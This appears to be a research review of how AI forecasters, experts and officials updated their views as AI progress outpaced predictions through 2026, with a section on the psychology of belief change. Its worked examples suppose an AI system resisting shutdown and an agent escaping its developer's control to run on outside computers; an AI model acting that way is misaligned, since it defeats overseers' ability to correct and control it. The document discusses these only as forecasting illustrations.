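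A milestone can also be reached without impressing anyone. One skeptic observed that evaluators might find the dangerous capabilities in a "Yes, but only barely" form, and that people would probably respond by strengthening safeguards. When asked about such a milestone, someone who expects AI to be dangerous may imagine an alarming case, while a skeptic imagines one that barely qualifies. Both could then follow their stated forecasts honestly and still disagree about whether what happened was what they had in mind.

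## Did forecasters change their views when AI beat their predictions?

Forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress between 2022 and 2026. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked the same people one of its questions twice, nine months apart. The second time, they expected AI to have a greater impact on society, and superforecasters had raised their expectations about twice as much as experts had. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison of the same people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

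### Scoring the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in September 2025, when 38 of its questions had resolved, on subjects including bioweapons, renewable energy and AI. Three were about how well AI would score by mid-2025 on standard tests of competition mathematics (MATH), exam knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY). Another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

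| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each result surprised both groups, but the experts had considered it two to four times as likely as the superforecasters had. This favours the experts, but the same general advance in language models probably explains all four results, so they are weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

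Participants in the tournament could have anticipated that AI would beat their predictions. *AI forecasting two years in* recounts that an earlier group of forecasters had also been asked about MATH and MMLU, and that by mid-2022, when the tournament was just starting, AI's scores were far above what most of that group had thought plausible. The tournament's participants went on to underestimate AI's progress too.

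Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters caught up partly because their caution about new technology, which made them less accurate on AI, made them more accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups also expected far more machinery for capturing carbon dioxide from the air than was built, and the experts' forecast was almost twice as high as the superforecasters'.

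Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so expecting little change was usually a good strategy. Skeptics who looked only at their overall score might not have noticed that this strategy had failed on the AI questions.

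The institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. So neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. But the accuracy scores combined every subject, and four AI results are too few to show which individuals understand AI best. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

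### The record up to late 2026

The expert panel's own predictions also soon proved too low. In the summer of 2025, the panel predicted AI scores on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that typically take specialists hours or days. The best AI score shown to panelists was 19%. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert forecast 31% by the end of 2025, 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. According to Todd, AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The median expert had given only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030.

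Other forecasters did better on the same test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, recruited mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to outdo people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. But within the group, people who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

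| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% (panel experts); 40% (AI Digest) | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% (panel experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Cybench, a test of hacking skill, end of 2025 | 62% (AI Digest) | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, end of 2025 | 88% (AI Digest) | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion (AI Digest) | $30.4 billion |
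| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, 2025 | 2% (AI Digest) | About 0.6% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert surveyed in late 2025 expected the top score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A new OpenAI model scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five of them.

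The panel also forecast how long a task AI could complete with 80% reliability, a figure that METR, the testing organisation, measures by the time a human expert would need. In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of one of Anthropic's models, which was already close to the year-end forecasts.

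Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Skeptics who expected impressive AI systems to change the economy slowly have therefore had less reason to revise their views than skeptics who expected AI progress to stall.

Some well-known people in the field have predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked four as misses, including Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. A site that tracks the most publicized predictions will probably find more misses than usual. Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that their forecasts for the next six months would have held up well if people had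 read them as covering the next six to 18. An official can therefore hear accurate reports that famous AI forecasts have failed and that expert panels have underestimated AI.

### Mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said "we're very far away" from AI being able to say anything serious about those problems. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

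In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. LEAP found that panelists who gave AI a high chance of solving one often cited this statement, while those who gave it a low chance mostly did not mention it or dismissed it as corporate talk. The forecasters who trusted Hassabis's statement did better this time, although a different company reached the milestone first.

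The scoring rules may hide part of this surprise from the forecasters. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is the Forecasting Research Institute's interview with Dan Mayland, who also works on the panel's research. Mayland gave AI a 2% chance of helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027 and a 40% chance by 2030, twice the panel's median for 2030. His 2027 forecast was low because he thought the Clay institute's two-year wait applied.

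On that reading, the Navier–Stokes solution will count for 2030 at the earliest, so a 2% forecast for 2027 will get a near-perfect Brier score of 0.0004. Mayland had worked this out in advance and said so. But someone who gave 2% because they thought AI couldn't do such mathematics would get the same score, and could take it as proof they were right.

### The same question, nine months apart

More recent surveys of AI researchers have given earlier dates for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares a survey published in 2018, whose median date was 2061, with one from 2023, whose median was 2047. Researchers may have changed their views because AI systems gained new abilities. But forecasters have long tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, and in 2023 a date of 2047 was 24 years away. A panel that asks the same people again can help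 show whether new abilities changed their views.

The expert panel has done so with its question about AI's impact on society, which uses the Technological Richter Scale. Nate Silver devised this scale to rank technologies by how much they changed society, much as the original Richter scale ranks earthquakes. Each level stands for a far larger impact than the one below:

- **Level 7:** a technology of the decade, such as credit cards
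- **Level 8:** the technology of the century, such as electricity
- **Level 9:** a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture
- **Level 10:** a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans

Panelists gave the probability that AI would be at each level, from 5 to 10, by the end of 2040. Multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results gives a panelist's expected level. The Forecasting Research Institute compared answers from the summer of 2025 with answers from April and May 2026, including those of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

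| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These changes are larger than they look. Raising a person's average by 0.20 means moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level, for example from "as important as electricity" to "as important as agriculture". In 2025, superforecasters most often gave their highest probability to a technology of the decade, and by 2026 to the technology of the century.

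The gap between experts and superforecasters also halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. The earlier tournament's AI results had contradicted superforecasters' predictions more than experts', and superforecasters then changed their forecasts more. This is close to what Tetlock and his colleagues hoped tournaments would achieve, and it happened without organised debate. But it does not show that forecasting caused the change, because panelists also read the news and used new AI models during those months, and there was no comparison group of similar people who made no forecasts. Members of the public on the panel forecast the same question and hardly changed their forecasts.

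Most individuals did not move far, although the 74% who stayed within one level of their earlier answer could include someone who went from level 8 almost to level 9. Oddly, 11% lowered their estimates by more than one level while AI was exceeding most forecasts. Some may have had good reasons, such as doubts about how quickly businesses would adopt AI, but others may just have answered differently on a different day. Asking some panelists the same question twice within a week or two would show how much of the movement is noise.

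The survey closed four months before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the panelists' reaction to the biggest surprise is still unknown.

Superforecasters' longer-term expectations also seem to have changed a great deal since 2022. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that at the end of that year's tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that "transformative" AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive by 2070. In the spring of 2026, the panel's median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected it in 2047. The definitions and groups differ, so the figures do not measure how much any individual's view changed.

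The 2022 number was also hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' own shorter-term forecasts. The summary put their predictions about the price of computing and spending on it into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and got about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Superforecasters may have had good reasons to reject the model, but those who accepted it could have found the conflict in 2022, without waiting for any question to resolve.

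### Expecting more from AI without fearing it more

The impact scale measures how much AI will change society, whether for better or worse. Superforecasters had raised their impact estimates the most, and in the same survey 69.8% of them expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. A superforecaster who went from "credit cards" to "electricity" may have become more worried, less worried or neither.

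A calculation shows how one surprise can justify either a higher estimate of the risk or no change. Suppose someone gave a 20% chance that the experts' picture of AI progress was right and an 80% chance that the superforecasters' was. For simplicity, take the two groups' probabilities for Olympiad gold, 8.6% and 2.3%, as what each picture predicted. After AI wins gold, the probability of the experts' picture becomes:

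(0.2 × 8.6) / (0.2 × 8.6 + 0.8 × 2.3) = 48%

If this person thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the experts' picture is right and 2% if the superforecasters' is, their overall estimate should rise from 3.6% to 5.9%. If they think the risk is 1% in both cases, perhaps because they expect people to keep control of AI however fast it improves, their estimate should stay at 1%. Both responses are reasonable given the same evidence about progress.

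Measuring how forecasters' estimates of the danger changed would require asking the same people the same risk question before and after the surprises of 2025 and 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AI-caused catastrophe in May and June 2026 but did not report any earlier answers for comparison. The next survey, which ran until July 7, was about benefits. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers disease, life expectancy, growth and life satisfaction, and does not report asking the catastrophe question again.

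Other projects, including the 2022 tournament and the 2023 adversarial collaboration, have asked people about the same AI risk more than once, but over short periods and mainly to see how they responded to each other. In late 2025, another study had experts rate AI risks anonymously in three rounds and revise their answers after seeing their peers' reasoning, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Changes between those rounds mostly show the effect of arguments, since there was little time for events to change the experts' views.

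A study of biological risk comes closer to linking an unexpected AI advance with danger. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported estimates from 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had not expected AI to cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. Because the participants had themselves linked AI capabilities to a higher risk of an epidemic, learning that AI had already crossed the threshold gave them a reason to worry more. No published follow-up appears to have asked whether they did.

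The AI Digest's forecasters, who were far more worried than most people, also underestimated this danger. Their median forecast was a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, which it did. Epoch AI explains that many of the forecasters had doubted that a model could meaningfully help non-experts create such a threat.

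### The cruxes from 2023

Most of the questions that the 2023 participants identified as cruxes cannot be settled yet, because they run until 2030. They include the most promising one, which is whether evaluators will find capabilities that would make leading AI systems hard to control. That question cannot be answered "no" before the deadline, and the one about average US growth cannot be answered at all until then.

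The question about famous mathematical problems has almost certainly been answered, unless its list or rules exclude both the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. Concerned participants had thought this outcome less likely than skeptics did, so they were, if anything, more surprised. But neither group had expected the answer to change its estimate of the risk much.

No one appears to have gone back to the 22 participants to check whether they were right about that. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives only their 2023 estimates. If the skeptics were still near 0.1% now, that would match what they said they would do.

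### Changing one's mind in public

The forecaster Robert de Neufville clearly revised his skeptical view, though his doubts were about AI's abilities, not about catastrophe. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He suspected they were the wrong tool because they did not seem good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He withdrew that objection in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026) because AI systems were by then solving important open problems in mathematics. He also pointed to a forecasting competition in which AI systems held five of the top ten places.

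The result changed de Neufville's mind because he had given a reason for doubting AI, and the proofs contradicted it. Someone who had only said "I'm not convinced" could have seen the same proofs without having to retract a specific claim. De Neufville has an interest in the matter, though, since he has been working with a company that builds AI forecasters.

Good Judgment has not been persuaded that AI has caught up with superforecasters, though it sells human forecasts and so has an interest in doubting this. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a survey from early 2026 in which the median superforecaster expected AI to overtake superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, by 2028. By July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had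 probably caught up. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that the test compares steadily improving machines with human forecasts collected once, in 2024.

That is a fair objection, but a competition with current human forecasters gave almost the same result. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Good Judgment can still say that humans are not behind, and four of the ten professionals beat every AI system, but in the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by about 20 points.

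People who already expected rapid progress had less to revise. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say their expected dates have become only slightly earlier, although better methods and evidence have made them somewhat more confident.

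Todd also expected fast progress, but he found specific errors in his own forecasts. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. In early 2025 he did not know whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and AI progress followed the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. A jump from 2% to 4% can reflect as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but he treated it more like one from 10% to 12%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts then became more accurate. Scored questions are meant to produce this kind of learning, and the ones he learned from resolved within months.

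It is much harder to find a prominent skeptic of AI catastrophe who published one probability before these results and a different one after. Skeptics' best-known wrong predictions are about what AI can do. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that AI would soon make this kind of progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, called the prediction "pure fantasy." Marcus was wrong about the mathematics, but his remark included no estimate of AI's danger that he could raise after the proofs.

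## Who changes their mind and who digs in?

People seldom dig in when shown evidence against their views. In large experiments, members of the public usually shift their views somewhat towards the evidence, and at the one AI event that researchers have measured, people new to the subject shifted most. The main exception is experts who interpret the world through a single theory. They barely change their views when events prove them wrong, and some become more certain. A forecasting exercise is therefore more likely to leave people with settled positions on AI risk unmoved than to make them dig in.

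### Students and the death penalty

The fear that people will dig in comes in large part from a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm, consistent views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they do not.

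Students rated the study that agreed with their view of the death penalty more highly. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the methods of the pro-deterrence study at 1.5 and those of the other study at −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, which means judging evidence more harshly when it contradicts one's beliefs. After reading both studies, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points further against it. If mixed evidence always had this effect, a workshop for skeptics and worried researchers would push their views further apart.

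The students hardened their views only after reading the details of each study. When they had seen only its result, both groups reported moving in the direction it supported. Supporters, for example, moved 0.7 points against the death penalty after the study that found no deterrence. The students then read about its methods, with criticisms and replies, and wrote an essay explaining their ratings. By the end, supporters reported that the same study had left them 0.7 points more in favour. The students seem to have hardened their views once they had material to argue with, which fits Crawford and Ruscio's finding that justifying a belief strengthens it.

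The experiment had two weaknesses. The students rated their own change in opinion, and there was no comparison group that read something else. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao re-examined the question in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) and concluded that people do move from a moderate position to a more extreme one after reading mixed evidence, but infrequently. Others move from neutral to a moderate opinion, which also spreads a group's answers apart without anyone hardening an existing opinion.

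### Larger experiments found movement towards the evidence

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) reports three survey experiments, two with workers on an online marketplace and one with a nationally representative sample. In one, which repeated the death penalty study, 118 people followed the original procedure and reported even more polarisation than the Stanford students had. Supporters said they had moved 2.6 points in favour, and opponents 3.1 points against. The researchers also randomly assigned other people to read different amounts of evidence on each side. Comparing those groups showed that both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they read. According to *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*, the same was true in all three experiments, and none of the eight corrections it lists to the published article changes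 a conclusion.

The participants still thought the study that supported their own view was better, so people can judge evidence unfairly and still learn from it. A skeptic may call a test for dangerous AI capabilities badly designed but raise their estimate of the risk after reading the result. Organisers should not take complaints about the evidence as proof that it had no effect.

The backfire effect is the stronger claim that correcting a false belief makes people hold it more firmly. The best-known example comes from a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for this effect on 52 issues, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised issues, where backfire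 seemed most likely, but no correction caused it.

*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) measured how many people move towards or away from evidence. In its experiments, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100. One statement was that the US economy does better under Democratic presidents, and its counterpart was that state economies do better under Republican governors. Participants then read supporting research attributed to a university and rated the same statements again. Depending on the topic and the experiment, 54% to 68% moved towards the evidence, 11% to 35% did not change their ratings and 11% to 25% moved away.

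Those who moved away may not have been reacting against what they had read. People often give slightly different answers when they use a 101-point scale twice, and the study had no group that rated the statements twice without reading anything. Average movement was about 18 to 20 points in the first experiment and 13 to 15 in the second.

People with extreme politics updated only slightly less than others. Someone one standard deviation more extreme than average updated by 1.0 to 1.5 points less, which is tiny compared with the average update. The study gives little support to the idea that people at the political extremes don't respond to evidence.

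These experiments measure what people say minutes after reading something, and Bowes and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the changes lasted. Participants may also have raised their ratings because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to. A correction about Iraq's weapons reports something investigators have already checked, which is impossible for an AI catastrophe that may happen by 2050. Explaining policies made people more extreme in one large Hong Kong study, so other kinds of exercise could still backfire even though the reading experiments found no such effect.

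### How far experts moved when they were wrong

Tetlock's 2005 study followed people with much more invested in their opinions. The 284 experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience in their field. To test whether they learned from events, he used each expert's own earlier statements to work out how much that expert should have changed their mind.

As Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes the standard, a consistent forecaster considers three things before an event: how confident they are in their view of the world (v), how likely the event is if that view is right (a), and how likely it is if the view is wrong (b). If the event happens, Bayes' rule gives the confidence they should have afterwards:

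New confidence = (v × a) / (v × a + (1 − v) × b)

Suppose a skeptic is 80% sure that AI systems will not resist human control. The skeptic thinks evaluators have a 10% chance of catching a leading system resisting shutdown next year if that view is right, and 60% if it is wrong. The skeptic's confidence should then fall to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.12) = 40% if evaluators catch one, and rise to 90% if they do not.

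Few of Tetlock's experts moved as far as such a calculation required, and how far they moved depended heavily on their style of thinking. He called the two styles hedgehogs and foxes, after an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and piece together conflicting information. When events surprised them, foxes moved 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs 19%. When events went their way, foxes moved 60% of the distance and hedgehogs 80%, according to LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*.

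The table applies those averages to the invented skeptic, who starts at 80%.

| | Confidence if evaluators catch a system | Confidence if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Following Bayes' rule | 40% | 90% |
| Moving like a typical fox | 56% | 86% |
| Moving like a typical hedgehog | 72% | 88% |

The hedgehog moves in the right direction in both cases but still drifts towards certainty. By the skeptic's own odds, evaluators have a 20% chance of catching a system. Given those odds, someone who followed Bayes' rule would end up at 80% on average, where they started. The fox would also average about 80%, but the hedgehog would average 85%. After several such questions, the hedgehog could become almost certain without moving against the evidence, by learning more from successful predictions than from failed ones. The same arithmetic applies to a worried hedgehog.

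Collins and LeCompte both report cases of hedgehogs becoming more confident after a failed forecast. This is the best evidence that a forecasting exercise can entrench people, and it comes from experts rather than the public. Tetlock and colleagues recall that he had promised these experts anonymity, so they were not protecting a public reputation. Experts who forecast under their own names would have that further reason to dig in, although Tetlock expects public scoring to make people more self-critical.

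Hedgehogs held all kinds of political opinions, and they could be on either side of the AI debate. A skeptic who judges every new result by the rule that technology always spreads slowly could be a hedgehog, and so could a worried researcher who interprets every result by analogy with what humans did to less intelligent species.

Most of Tetlock's experts, including the foxes, set their odds as if their own view of the world were certainly right, and seldom considered how likely an event would be if that view were wrong. Many also misremembered their forecasts, believing they had given the actual outcome a higher probability than they had. This is one practical reason to write forecasts down, since people who think they predicted an outcome see no need to revise their views.

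### Open-minded people can move too far

Foxes did worse than hedgehogs in one exercise. Around the time of a Quebec independence referendum, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. He then split the possible outcomes into detailed scenarios, with different election results, economic conditions and levels of ill feeling, and asked for the probability of each. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among foxes.

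Experts then had to adjust their probabilities so that they added up to 1. Hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes shifted towards the scenarios they had just imagined, which cut the foxes' accuracy to about the hedgehogs' level. Collins thinks people who promote scenario exercises should take this risk seriously, since the exercise confused foxes without opening hedgehogs' minds.

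Spending an afternoon imagining ten detailed ways for AI to kill a million people could have a similar effect. The most flexible participants might leave much more worried because the scenarios were vivid, while the most rigid might not change their views. Organisers who judged the exercise by how many people changed their minds would consider it a partial success.

### Seven defences after a failed forecast

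Experts whose forecasts had failed rarely said their theory was wrong. LeCompte lists seven defences they used instead. Suppose, for example, that two people forecast whether an AI agent will, by the end of 2027, escape its developer's control and run on outside computers for at least a week. A concerned person gives this an 80% chance and a skeptic gives it 2%. One of them will look badly wrong, and either could use any of the defences.

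| Defence | The concerned person, if no agent escapes | The skeptic, if one does |
|---|---|---|
| The test was flawed | Companies would have kept an escape quiet | Researchers had switched off the normal security |
| An outside shock interfered | A surprise new law forced companies to tighten security | A foreign spy stole the model and released it |
| It almost happened, or almost didn't | An agent ran freely for five days | Staff nearly shut it down on the sixth day |
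| Wrong only on timing | It will happen by 2029 | It was bound to happen in the 2030s and came early |
| Nobody can predict such things | AI changes too fast for anyone to give dates | One freak event reveals nothing about the next |
| It was the right mistake | Too much warning is safer than too little | Missing one harmless escape is better than crippling a useful industry |
| Bad luck | The 20% chance came up | The 2% chance came up |

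Any of these defences can be true. A person who gives each of a series of events an 80% chance should be wrong about one in five of them, so the concerned person could reasonably blame bad luck once. The forecasters who expected governments to restrict AI releases had a fair complaint about the rules of their question after the US government suspended access to two models that were already public. Todd argues that company leaders' six-month forecasts hold up well if people read them as covering six to 18 months. This is the timing defence, but with a stated range that others can check.

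Tetlock's evidence that experts were making excuses is that they used their defences selectively. Many asked for credit because their own prediction had nearly come true, but almost nobody argued that a rival deserved the same credit. He also rescored the forecasts to allow for the defences. Hedgehogs caught up with foxes only if he gave implausibly generous credit for near misses, and none of his adjustments for "right mistakes" closed the gap.

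Some hedgehogs complained that the questions covered too short a period and that long-term trends would prove them right. They believed in many incompatible trends, so only a few of them could have been right. People on both sides of the AI debate can make the same complaint, because most of their disagreement concerns the decades after 2030. Someone who relies on it can dismiss the result of any question that could resolve soon, so they have little to gain from a milestone forecast.

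### A public event at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, its co-author and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as that systems trained on human writing may understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

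Attendees took the same anonymous survey before and after the event. They chose from seven ranges to estimate how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched. Most of them (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Those who had known least about the subject were the most likely to raise their estimate.

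| How much people already knew | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments. But only two of the ten experts changed their answers, which could easily be chance (p = 0.25). Two people each choosing the next range down in the middle of the scale would be enough to produce the whole fall. The other eight may have already heard the arguments, so their unchanged answers don't show that they were closed-minded.

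How worried attendees were beforehand did not significantly predict whose views changed, so there is no sign that less worried attendees resisted more. But few attendees were skeptics in the sense used here. The attendees' average starting estimate was about three times the 16.2% average that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, though that question did not include the assumption that companies would go ahead unimpeded. Attendees had also chosen to come to a talk with an alarming title, and half of them are missing from the matched results.

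The study also had no control group. Surveying similar people before and after a skeptical talk or an unrelated one would have shown how much of the rise came from these arguments. Some attendees may have given higher numbers because they had just listened for an hour to a speaker who wanted them to. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors.

The audience also became more certain. The share who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%, and people who raised their estimates tended to gain confidence. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people updated their beliefs. But this audience was already unusually worried, so higher estimates held with more certainty could also be described as entrenchment. Which description is right depends on how good the arguments were, and that can't be determined from a survey. The study is about persuasion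 rather than forecasting, since nobody at the event forecast a milestone or saw a question resolve.

### Scientists who tested their theories together

The AI researchers and superforecasters who worked together in 2023 changed their estimates only slightly, and scientists in other fields have mostly done the same. Tetlock and colleagues took as their model the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's joint projects with his critics, which had mixed results. Around 2001, Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig ran experiments on an error people make in judging probabilities, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and still disagreed afterward about what some of the results meant. In a 2022 lecture, Kahneman said that people hardly ever change their minds about anything that matters to them.

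A year later Kahneman took part in an exception. He had reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stops rising once income passes about $75,000 a year, and Matthew Killingsworth had since found that it keeps rising. With Mellers helping again, the two reanalysed Killingsworth's data and agreed that happiness levels off as income rises only among the least happy fifth of people. Both probably found it easier to change their minds because each had been partly right.

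A group of laboratories ran a similar test of two leading theories of consciousness and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of both theories had agreed in advance on what each predicted, and the researchers then recorded brain activity in 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories. Neither camp gave up its theory, and supporters pointed to limits of the experiment, which is the first of the defences Tetlock's experts used.

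Bowes and colleagues' study of political rigidity was also an adversarial collaboration. Some of the collaborators had argued that conservatives are more rigid, some that both sides are equally rigid, and some that extremists are the most rigid. They listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity, and the only one they all accepted was how far people update their beliefs when they see evidence. They then agreed on the size and direction of every effect. Conservatives updated slightly less than liberals, by about two or three points on average.

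The authors disagreed about what this meant. Those who think conservatives are more rigid could cite the small difference that appeared in both experiments, while those who think the two sides are alike could cite how close it was to zero. The authors had deliberately not decided beforehand how large an effect would matter. They wrote that researchers, including themselves, may need to update their beliefs, but they did not measure their own beliefs before and after, so nobody can check whether they did.

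Participants in the 2023 AI project wrote down how much the answer to each forecasting question would change their estimate of the risk. It will be hard to tell whether committing in writing makes people more willing to change their minds until more of those questions resolve.

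## How do government officials respond to forecasts?

Officials revise their beliefs when researchers show them evidence, and in one large experiment some also changed their policy on sending letters to remind people to pay their taxes. Nothing comparable exists for AI, because the studies that tracked forecasts of AI risk recruited superforecasters, researchers and think-tank staff, but few or no serving officials. Governments have also run forecasting tournaments for their own staff. These produced many forecasts, but hardly any decisions have been publicly traced to them.

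### What officials do with new evidence

Brazilian mayors directly control much local policy, including preschools. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. The officials could then see the result of a randomised trial and estimate again. On average, they gave up lottery tickets worth roughly $36 to see it. Most moved their estimates towards the result, and moved them further when the trial was large. About a quarter did not change their estimates. The officials did not, on average, give extra weight to results that confirmed what they already thought, although the experiment measured their beliefs only minutes after they read the results.

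In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville ran a similar test with 400 people they met mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers and aid agency staff. The policymakers expected aid programmes to have larger effects than the researchers did, and were more certain, even though they knew less about the programmes.

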